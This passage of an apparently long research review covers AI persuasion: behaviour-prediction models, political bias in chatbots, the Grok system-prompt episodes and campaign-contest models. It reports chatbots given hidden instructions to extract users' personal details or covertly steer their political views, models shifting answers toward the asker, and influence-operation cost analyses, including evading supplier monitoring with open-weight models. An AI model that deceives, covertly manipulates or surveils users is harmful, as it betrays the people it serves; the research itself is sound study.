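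It is unclear how much of the individual such a copy captures. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), an article in *Science News*, reports a study which found that "digital twins" do not yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on. The two findings may be compatible. Many people give the same answer to many survey questions, so a simulation can get most answers right while missing what sets one person apart.

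#### Centaur

Another approach is to train a model directly on records of human choices, as Marcel Binz and colleagues did in 2025 with Centaur (described in Oh and Gobet, 2026, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*). They started with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and used 160 psychology experiments written out as plain text. In one experiment, people learn to sort shapes into two categories. The text contains the rules, followed by the shape the participant sees (a small white triangle), the button they press, and the correct category. Binz and colleagues trained the model only to predict what the participants chose. The data contained 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people.

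Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on participants who were not in the training data, and it predicted their choices better than models that psychologists had designed for those experiments. It also worked on some tasks that were not in its training data. Oh and Gobet rebuilt Centaur and found that it typically gave a probability of about 59% to the choice a person actually made (a score of 0.524 on their logarithmic scale).

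Critics suspect that Centaur ignores the task and just continues the pattern of someone's earlier button presses, which could work well because people repeat themselves. Two studies from 2025 found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or left little besides the earlier choices. This matters for influence because a model that only continues patterns ignores the content of a new offer, so it can't predict how someone will react to it.

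Each of those studies covered only four experiments. Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on the same data and removed parts of the text in about thirty experiments. When they replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders, the models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance. This is good evidence that models of this kind use the content of a task, though the test used smaller models related to Centaur rather than Centaur itself.

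The results on new experiments are less encouraging. Oh and Gobet tested their 14 models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data, and only three of the models predicted people's choices better than an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model with no training on behaviour. For a campaigner this is probably a bigger limitation than the suspected shortcut, because almost every campaign puts people in a situation that no laboratory has studied. Oh and Gobet recommend such models for the modest purpose of estimating how much of the behaviour in a familiar kind of experiment can be predicted at all.

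#### Chiron

Chiron, a model from Peking University, draws on a wider range of human records. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained it on three tasks at once. The first was to estimate 109 psychological traits and attitudes from people's writing or questionnaire answers. The second was to predict answers that the researchers had held back, such as how someone would judge cheating on taxes, given their views on family and work. The third was to reproduce the spread of answers in published experiments. Because data on individual participants were seldom public, the researchers generated virtual participants whose answers matched the published averages and standard deviations.

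Chiron was tested on people who were not in the training data, across 29 areas of behaviour, including four left out of the prediction training. It predicted 50.4% of individual answers correctly, a clear improvement on the 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models, but it was still wrong about half the time. Its estimates of people's traits had an average correlation of 0.39 with what people reported about themselves, so they accounted for only about 15% of the variation. The individual test also consisted mostly of questionnaire answers and labels for people's writing, so it is weak evidence of how well Chiron predicts purchases or votes.

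Chiron's largest advantage was in predicting the size of experimental effects. Simulated people tend to answer too much alike, which distorts effects measured in standard deviations. For example, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations if real answers have a standard deviation of 25, but 1 standard deviation if the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 5. Across 15 experiments kept out of training, Chiron's average error was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.9 for the general-purpose models.

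An error of 0.22 is still large for a campaigner. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, it is 5.5 points, which is more than the effect ordinary online workers had as persuaders in the contest with experts. Chiron got the direction of the effect right in about 90% of cases, so it too seems better suited to choosing between messages than to forecasting how well a message will work.

### Inferring what people have not said

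One of Chiron's exercises was to read someone's everyday tweets and pick the mental health condition associated with them, such as ADHD or PTSD. Many people worry most about predictions like this, because they concern things a person may have chosen to keep private.

General-purpose models could already infer personal details about writers from their text in 2023. In tests on real Reddit profiles, *Beyond Memorization* (2023) found that the best model's first guess at attributes such as location, income or sex was right up to 85% of the time. People give such details away without noticing, for example by complaining about a particular road junction.

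The same paper showed how a chatbot could draw personal details out of users. It had hidden instructions to find out where the user lived, their age and their sex while appearing to make small talk. After the user's opening remark, the chatbot invented a personal experience, asked a casual question related to it, and kept a private summary of what it had learned and what it still needed. Any campaigner who can write a system prompt can give a chatbot similar instructions.

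Users seem poorly prepared for chatbots that try to extract personal information. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* describes a study of such chatbots, presented at a security conference in Seattle. William Seymour, one of the researchers, said there was a "huge gap" between people's awareness of the privacy risks and how they then share information. He suggested that people find it harder to suspect an ulterior motive because chatbots are new.

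Detecting lies is a different task from working out a fact that someone has hinted at. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) notes that people detect lies barely better than chance, partly because they look for the wrong signs and partly because lies leave only weak ones. In the study, people and a language model rewrote true and false statements to fool an automatic lie detector. The model was better than people at making lies sound true, but it failed to make true statements sound like lies. Anyone who relies on software to catch lies in writing therefore has to expect liars to use software too. If the signs are as weak as this research suggests, better models may not be much better at detecting lies, because they can't recover information that the text doesn't contain.

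### Does prediction lead to influence?

The most direct evidence on whether acting on forecasts changes behaviour comes from messages that tell American patients about their prescriptions. *Beyond One-shot* (Luo, Agarwal and Gao, 2026) reports two rounds of field experiments on these messages, covering 693,139 patient visits. In the first, behavioural experts worked with a chatbot to write 13 versions of the message, and the researchers recorded how many patients clicked the link in each. In the second, an AI agent analysed those results and wrote 17 new versions.

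The agent's best message got 69.8% of patients to click, 6.5 percentage points more than the baseline message. An earlier paper on the project, *PAME-AI* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2025), explains how the agent worked. It first checked records that included each patient's age, sex, location and type of prescription. It then calculated which messages had worked well for which patients, tested general hypotheses about why, and used the hypotheses that passed to write new messages. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. *Beyond One-shot* calls the process autonomous, but *PAME-AI* describes how people reviewed the agent's questions, checked its hypotheses and advised on the design.

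Picking the best of 17 messages after the fact somewhat exaggerates its lead, because the winner has usually also been lucky. But the second round had 248,448 visits, so luck can't account for much of the lead. If those visits were spread evenly over the round's 20 messages (17 new ones and three earlier winners), each click rate would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, and choosing the highest of 17 would add less than one point on average. The lead was 7.5 points when the earlier paper came out, after 74,908 visits. It has shrunk a little with more data but is still large.

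Whether the agent was better than the experts is less clear, because the agent learned from the results of 444,691 visits, and the experts wrote their messages before those results existed. Experts with the same data might have done as well. A higher click rate also may not mean that more patients collect or take their medicine, since clicking a link is a small step.

The agent's data seem to have mattered more than its reasoning. Luo and colleagues asked leading language models to predict which messages would succeed without showing them the trial results, and the models failed. GPT-4 did well without trial data in the *Nature* study, most likely because its task was easier. Versions of a short prescription notice are much more alike than the texts in 70 separate survey experiments, and small differences are hard to forecast. Luo and colleagues also found that general theories of behaviour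 did not hold consistently in this setting, so those theories would have misled a model that had learned them from books.

An organisation that contacts enough people can learn what works by trial and error, without forecasting what they will do. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025) describes a system in a financial app that chooses when to contact each customer, through which channel, and with what wording. The system starts with no information about the customers and uses a method called Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible values for how well each option works. For each choice, it draws one value at random from every range and takes the option with the highest draw, then narrows that option's range after recording what the customer did. Over time, it chooses the effective options more often but still occasionally tries the uncertain ones.

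### How much does tailoring add?

Two studies found that AI systems were little or no more persuasive when they tailored what they said to each person, despite the common fear that a system could know someone well enough to find the words that work on them alone. The *Levers* study, the largest test of this idea, found a gain of less than a point. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts gave GPT-4 personal details about some of their 8,587 participants, and the written messages it tailored to those people were no more persuasive than its general ones.

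Other studies found larger effects from personalisation. In 2024 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that messages ChatGPT had tailored to a person's psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones, based on studies with 1,788 people. The studies relied largely on people's own ratings of how persuasive a message was, which can differ from how much it changes their minds. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was clearly more persuasive than human debaters. Without those facts, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. These results suggest that the personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive, but they don't establish it, because one version can show a clear lead over humans and the other an unclear one even if the two are equally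 persuasive.

The large studies deserve more weight because they compared tailored and general messages directly and measured changes in opinion. Tailoring might still help more for consumer products, where people's tastes differ more than their responses to policy arguments do, or when a system has years of someone's private conversations instead of a short questionnaire.

Tailoring may have added so little because the same arguments work about equally well on most people, or because people differ in ways that models can't yet predict. Some evidence supports the second explanation. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, meaning cases where the effect of one factor depends on another. Tailoring relies on interactions, since it helps only if a message that works on one sort of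 person fails on another.

A conversation is also partly tailored already. When someone says they oppose a tax because it would hurt small shops, the AI system can answer that objection without knowing their age or how they voted. This may partly explain why conversations are more persuasive than single messages, and it leaves less for a personal profile to add.

Knowledge of individuals probably helps more with deciding whom to approach. The petition experiments gained most of their extra signatures from existing supporters, so a campaigner who can tell supporters from opponents can talk mainly to supporters, who are more likely to be persuaded to sign. Even forecasts that are often wrong can save money this way, as long as contacting the wrong person costs little.

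The forecasting models are cheap and easy to get. Ye and colleagues have published Chiron's code, data and model. Oh and Gobet trained each of their models on a single graphics processor in 3 to 49 hours, and found that one with 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on familiar experiments. Records of how hundreds of thousands of people responded to different messages are much harder to obtain, and the results of the prescription trials depended on them. A pharmacy chain or a large app collects such records through its normal business, while a small charity would need years to send that many messages.

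## Who gains when some campaigners have better AI than others?

A campaigner with better AI than its opponents gains an advantage, but probably a brief one, because the opponents can soon get models that are nearly as good. Money, data and an existing audience are harder to match, and cheap AI may make them matter more.

### What AI replaces

Large persuasion efforts used to need many people to write and talk, and those people could refuse, leak or do the job badly. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes how relying on people hampered Russian influence operations (covert attempts to sway an audience). Russian military intelligence ran a fake news site about Syria under the names of invented journalists. An editor at another publication began to investigate after noticing that the invented journalists plagiarised one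 another. A later Russian operation hired real freelancers who did not know whom they were working for, and it was exposed when they looked into their employer. A language model can write such articles in seconds, so an operation no longer has to plagiarise or hire outsiders.

The labour was cheap but not free. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) collects reports of Russian operations that paid between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts or comments an hour, which works out at about 44 cents a post. Hiring staff also created a security risk, and some of these figures are public only because of it. In 2022 a reporter from the St Petersburg publication *Fontanka* passed a job interview at one operation, then published its pay and its quota of 200 comments a shift.

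Musser compares this with a team in which a model writes and a person checks. Let w be the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α how many times faster a person can check a post than write one, I the cost of generating a post, and p the share of the model's posts that are good enough to use. A usable post then costs

(w / (α × L) + I) / p

Suppose a worker earns $5 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour, so each post costs 50 cents. If a model generates posts for one cent each, the worker checks them five times faster than he could write them, and half are usable, then each usable post costs 22 cents. Musser estimates savings of up to 70% with a highly reliable model. Models in 2023 needed more checking than current ones, so the savings are probably larger today.

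Campaigners who rent a model risk exposure by its supplier. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, points out that suppliers' security teams can spot misuse, shut the operation down and publicise it. Campaigners can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Musser likewise finds that suppliers' monitoring adds little to an operation's costs when open alternatives exist.

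Most of this concerns the price of persuasion rather than its quality. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues expected AI's main effect to be cheap persuasion at roughly human level. The 2026 expert study changed that expectation, since AI can now provide campaigners with conversations that are both cheaper and more persuasive.

### A contest between two campaigns

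A simple model gives a sense of what the better persuader is worth. Suppose campaigns A and B compete, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the persuasion. If s is a campaign's spending and e the effectiveness of what it buys, then

A's chance = (s_A × e_A) / (s_A × e_A + s_B × e_B)

Economists often use formulas like this for lobbying and other contests in which money improves the odds without guaranteeing victory. We can use two results from Hackenburg and colleagues as measures of effectiveness. AI systems moved opinion by 13.9 points in the first two experiments, and elite debaters moved it by 8.3.

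| Who has AI | A's chance if spending is equal | A's chance if A spends twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 67% |
| Only A | 63% | 77% |
| Only B | 37% | 54% |
| Both | 50% | 67% |

When two campaigns spend the same amount and only one has AI, that campaign wins 63% of the time. (The figure is 61% if AI's effect is taken to be 12.9 points, its average over all three opinion experiments.) Its opponent would have to spend about two-thirds more to have an equal chance of winning. When one side is richer, its advantage grows if it gets AI first, but the contest becomes nearly even if the poorer side does.

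When both sides have AI, their chances return to what they were before, so the richer side regains its advantage. In this model, AI shifts power between campaigners only while access is unequal.

A campaign gains much less from having a slightly better model than from having AI at all. In the *Levers* study, models trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinion by about 1.6 points more. If one side's AI moves opinion by 13.9 points and the other's by 12.3, the better-equipped side wins 53% of the time.

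### When conversations cost almost nothing

The table is based on the assumption that a pound buys the same number of conversations with or without AI. In reality, AI reduces the cost of holding a conversation but not the cost of finding people to talk to. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured both costs for a political chatbot in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations. Running the chatbot cost about 5 cents per conversation, and advertising brought the total to $3.68 per conversation.

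Suppose a human persuader earns $15 an hour and needs 14 minutes per conversation. Wages add $3.50 to the same $3.63 advertising cost, for a total of $7.13 per conversation. The campaign with AI can hold almost twice as many conversations for the same money, and each is more persuasive. Together, these advantages raise its chance of winning at equal spending from 63% to about 76%.

Making the AI even cheaper would hardly help, because only 5 cents are left to save. Once both campaigns use AI, they spend nearly 99% of their money bidding against each other for people's attention. Chen and colleagues note that advertising prices already rise as elections approach.

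Attention is also limited. Chen and colleagues ran a second advertisement that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, which would matter only in a close race. The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is consistent with this, since an assistant in ordinary use has few chances to persuade.

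Chen and colleagues estimated that winning a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video advertisements. This comparison is fragile because they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in their survey experiments, but that the advertisements would have only 1% of their experimental effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. With the median estimate of 14%, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7. However, the researchers used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were no more persuasive than the videos. Newer models would probably lower the chatbot's cost per vote, though not the cost of finding people to talk to.

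### What the contest model leaves out

The formula depends only on the ratio between the two effects, not on their size. Five to ten months after the expert study's conversations, AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' to 0.4. With those numbers, the formula has the side with AI winning 83% of the time, even though little of either campaign's effect remains. The formula is more plausible for conversations held shortly before a vote.

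Hackenburg and colleagues compared each persuader with a neutral chat, so their figures don't show what happens when the same voter hears both sides. The model also leaves out candidates, events and settled loyalties, and in a safe seat even a large lead in persuasion may not change the result.

Above all, it describes a single contest, and power becomes concentrated only if the winner can use the victory to keep winning.

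### Reshaping opinion over many rounds

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that can pay to change public opinion over many rounds. In each round the elite prefers one of two policies, such as keeping or ending rent control, and its preference may change with circumstances. It can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it. Large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones, and opinion changes only when the elite pays to change it.

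Let H be the value to the elite of getting its way, and let a shift of x in public support cost k × x², the form Kunievsky uses for the numerical examples. Leaving the future aside, the elite will pay for a shift of at most

Δ = √(H / k)

If H is 1 and k is 25, Δ is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. An elite whose policy has 35% support will raise it to 50%. If support is only 25%, the elite will give up, because the 25-point shift it needs would cost more than the policy is worth.

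An elite that looks ahead has a further reason to shape public opinion, because an evenly split public makes it easier to change policy later. If 80% of the public supports rent control and the elite later wants to end it, it will have to move opinion by 30 points. If the public is evenly split, it can switch policy without moving opinion first. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that cheaper persuasion brings it there faster. Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". It is strongest when the elite expects its preference to change soon, so better forecasting could strengthen or weaken it.

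When two rival elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies, an evenly split public becomes risky for the present ruler, because the next one can exploit the split just as easily. The present ruler may prefer to push opinion just beyond the rival's reach, into what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". When Δ is 20 points, 70% support for a policy is enough, because the effort needed to overturn it would leave the rival no better off.

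Cheaper persuasion makes a majority harder to lock in. If k falls from 25 to 6.25, Δ doubles to 40 points, and a majority has to reach 90% to be safe. If k falls below 4, even unanimous support is not safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of long contests, expensive persuasion tends to leave opinion locked in place, while cheap persuasion drives it to an even split.

This result has mixed implications for the concentration of power. When persuasion is very cheap, neither rival can entrench a policy, so the contest stays open. But public opinion then follows whoever holds office, so the need for a majority hardly restrains them.

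The model has serious weaknesses as a guide to unequal AI. Both elites face the same persuasion costs, so neither ever has the better technology. The side out of power cannot persuade, whereas real oppositions campaign constantly. Power changes hands on a fixed schedule, so nobody can use persuasion to stay in office. "Polarization" means only an even split of opinion, not hostility. Kunievsky acknowledges leaving out the harms of polarization, such as political violence. The model has not been fitted to any data.

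The most doubtful assumption in Kunievsky's model may be that shifts in opinion last. If most of a shift fades within months, as it did in the expert study, an elite has little reason to shift opinion two years before it might need the change. Schools or state television, which the model also covers, might have more lasting effects, but the evidence on AI conversations does not yet support the assumption.

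Kunievsky doesn't analyse unequal persuasion costs, but the same reasoning suggests that they could concentrate power. Suppose one elite can afford to move opinion by 20 points and its rival, whose costs are four times as high, by only 10. If 65% of people support a policy, the first elite can overturn that majority and its rival cannot. The first elite could then keep opinion in a range where only it can change policy. It would hold this power only as long as the gap in persuasive ability lasted.

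### How quickly others catch up

Campaigners with better AI will probably have only a small advantage, because even the cheapest models have long been good enough for some kinds of influence. Goldstein and colleagues recount that in 2019 a medical student at Harvard used GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model, to write comments that he submitted to a public consultation on health insurance in Idaho. Volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people.

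Lower costs help small groups most where they previously could not take part at all. A local charity that could never pay a team of canvassers can now run a chatbot that talks to everyone who visits its website. Among groups that could already campaign, if everyone's costs fall by the same percentage, richer groups keep the same proportional advantage in how much persuasion they can buy.

Open-weight models also limit how long anyone can keep a better system to themselves. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and shows the gap shrinking from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months.

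These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

None of these indexes measures persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested only closed models against the experts. But the gap between open and closed models may be smaller in persuasion than in general ability. The AI systems outperformed the debaters mostly because they could write more in the time available, and open models also write quickly. In the *Levers* study, extra training for persuasion made a small open model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

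A lead of a few months could still decide an election if a stronger model comes out shortly before the vote. It could keep opponents out of power for long only if they failed to adopt the next open model. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, expects that every campaign will soon use such tools, so campaigns will have broadly equal access and differ in how they use them.

But closed models could pull further ahead. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, suggests that makers of closed models may gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from users. Makers of open models get far less of this feedback because people run those models on their own machines. If such training makes models better at holding people's attention or winning their agreement, the gap in persuasion could grow even while the gap on ordinary tests stays small.

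### What stays unequal

Access to data is one lasting difference between campaigners. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the model that picked the most persuasive replies in the *Levers* study on 56,283 conversations and records of how people's opinions had changed. Chen and colleagues could recruit people through a survey company for $2.39 per conversation. At that price, a similar collection would cost about $135,000, which a national party could easily afford but most local groups could not.

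The expert study has withheld most of its transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. This keeps the data from malicious campaigners but leaves organisations that can collect their own data with an advantage.

So far the advantage is modest for users of the best models. Choosing replies in this way added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models but only about 0.6 points to that of leading commercial ones. Data may help more with tasks where good arguments are not enough, such as finding which wording gets patients to open a message about their prescription.

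Even with perfect data, a campaigner has to reach people. A covert operation needs convincing accounts as well as text, and platforms can make these harder to create by requiring users to prove who they are. Goldstein and colleagues expect firms that sell influence to become more important, because those that automate their writing may gain an advantage over competitors. They add that some of these firms look like ordinary marketing companies, so AI suppliers will probably give them access. Clients with money could then buy distribution that a volunteer group would have to build for itself.

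The largest difference may be between campaigners who have to buy attention and those who already have it. A party with millions of email addresses, or a shop whose app is on many people's phones, can start conversations without advertising. On Chen and colleagues' figures, it would pay 5 cents per conversation, while a newcomer would pay $3.68. Most people on a party's list already support it, so the party would gain mainly donations and votes from them, and fewer converts. The companies that run popular chatbots have the same cost advantage with a much broader public, and their users start the conversations themselves.

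## What influence do the companies that make AI systems hold over their users?

Companies that supply AI models can strongly affect what their users buy, but in the best test so far, secretly steering users' politics had only a small effect. Even when every campaigner rents the same model on the same terms, the supplier decides what the model will argue for, what it refuses to do, which sources it consults and what it leaves out.

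Suppliers also have a large audience. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at more than 1 billion a week. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots. Fewer people ask them about politics. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton researchers in the Algorithms+Elections Project, cites two surveys in which 8% and 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on the wording of the question.

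### Where a supplier can tilt the answers

Post-training probably gives a supplier the most thorough control, because it shapes the model's behaviour in every product built on it, including the chatbots of rival campaigners. Some suppliers treat political lean as a feature to adjust and advertise. According to The New Republic, when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the company said that leading models leaned left and boasted that the new model's lean was "comparable to Grok", Elon Musk's chatbot.

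A model's positions can also change between versions without announcement. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared how two releases of Grok, one in February 2026 and one in July, answered questions about abortion. The newer release took noticeably different positions and was more willing to answer conservatives. The comparison can't show whether the company changed the training, the instructions or both.

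A supplier can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, faster than it can retrain a model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users cannot see the edit and may attribute the resulting behaviour to the model itself. The paper reproduces several versions of the instructions for one Grok feature, all from a single week.

Refusals determine who can use a persuasive system. If a model writes fundraising appeals for one side of a dispute but not the other, the other side loses a persuader that may be better than its own professionals. But refusals can also limit a company's influence. In the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections, the Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask for voting advice through their own accounts, and only 2 of the 576 answers recommended a vote outright.

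When a model searches the web before answering, the choice of sources matters. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test by Convovo, a design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and required a single name. Grok 4.7 named the Republican 92% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat 97% of the time. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

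The sources seem to have mattered a good deal, since Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also noticed extra instructions hidden from the user in some of Grok's requests. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit supports that objection, but a firm that built a voting guide on the same interface could pass the lean on to its own users.

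### The Grok episodes

The best-documented case of a chatbot pushing its maker's politics began on 14 May 2025, when Grok, made by Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had previously accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", according to SpaceDaily.

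xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had bypassed its review process. xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring and published the prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

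If xAI's account is accurate, the company never decided to steer anyone, but one person with access was able to change what a widely used chatbot told the public. The attempt was so clumsy that users noticed it within hours, and it probably didn't persuade many people.

xAI made official changes to Grok's system prompt that July, and Fortune (2025) reported that users then saw its answers move to the right. One answer called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a later test of such edits. New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. They also found that some of the edits had followed complaints from Musk.

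FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes a passage reporting that, by 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A few sentences of instructions can therefore move a chatbot's politics within days, but the owner may not get the change he wants on every subject.

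That same month, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that when users asked for the model's opinion, it inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). xAI then added an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of either. If xAI's explanation is right, a chatbot can repeat its owner's opinions without anyone telling it to.

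Musk has continued to use Grok's politics as a selling point. In March 2026, he and xAI promoted a new version, Grok 4.20, as the only "non-woke" platform (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*).

### Leanings that nobody planned

Much of the political lean in chatbots is probably unintended. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Eight competitors are unlikely to have agreed on this, so similar training data and methods are a more plausible cause.

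According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, people in the same research judged Grok the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025, although its owner had been trying to achieve the opposite. Grok's preference for Republicans in October 2026 suggests that he has since had more success. But the two tests are not directly comparable, since the first asked people to rate models' answers about issues and the second made models choose between candidates after a web search.

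A model's political lean also depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models. All six answered the usual test questions more like Democrats than Republicans, but their answers changed when a different kind of person seemed to be asking. The Princeton researchers found a small effect of this kind in ordinary accounts, where ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party when it could draw on its memory of past conversations. A chatbot that leans towards each user's politics may harden existing opinions, but it does not move the public towards anything its supplier wants.

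Unintended bias can still help one party, but it gives the supplier little power because nobody chooses its direction. The distinction between intended and unintended bias is less clear when a company measures a bias, finds it convenient and leaves it in place. Outsiders can't tell this apart from an accident. The best evidence of intent is a record of who changed the instructions and when, so the July edits to Grok are better evidence than any single audit of its opinions.

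If AI systems from different companies lean in opposite directions, their effects on the public may partly cancel out, as long as no single company has most of the users and governments do not press all the companies in the same direction.

### Eight weeks of covert steering

*Covert steering* means building an AI system to nudge its users toward a hidden aim. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota by email.

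After 3,160 people had used an AI assistant normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The other two groups used the assistant without that instruction. At the end, the 632 people in one of these groups each had a single, openly persuasive conversation with it about basic income.

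In a hidden instruction, the researchers told the model to wait until the conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or automation, and then to add a sentence or two for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into talk about money. They also paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

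Even so, the assistant had few opportunities to steer people. After five weeks, only a third of the steered group had come across the subject of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

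Covert steering moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about zero to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it roughly ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, steering changed the result by about 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

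The scarcity of opportunities explains only part of this gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for the people the steering reached, and the effect of the open conversation was still about five times as large. One likely reason is that the steered conversations said less about basic income. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per steered conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

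Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Steering moved opinion by about 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered a chance to bring up the subject in the previous 24 hours, and by 0.06 among those who had such a conversation in the previous week. This is weak evidence of fading, because people who talked about money just before the survey may differ from the rest.

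Velez and colleagues find the results reassuring for three reasons. Ordinary use offers few openings for political persuasion, and a passing remark persuades few people. Outside auditors can detect steering because it has to appear in the answers. The steered group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and said they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

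The last reason is weaker than the others. The steered group did not send significantly fewer messages and trusted the service as much as everyone else. Their payments may have kept them using it, so the experiment shows that people complained a little, but not that a company would lose customers.

### How many votes would that be?

The effect on an election depends on how many voters use the assistant. If u is the share of voters who use it and e the effect on those users, then

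shift in the vote = u × e

| Share of voters using the assistant | Shift in the vote (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.4 to 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −0.8 to 1.9 |

The middle row would apply if half of all voters used chatbots and half of those voters used this one. A referendum heading for a tie would then end at 50.25% to 49.75%, a margin of 50,000 if 10 million votes were cast. An effect of that size would change the result of a very close contest but not of most others. The data are also consistent with no effect, or with one nearly four times as large.

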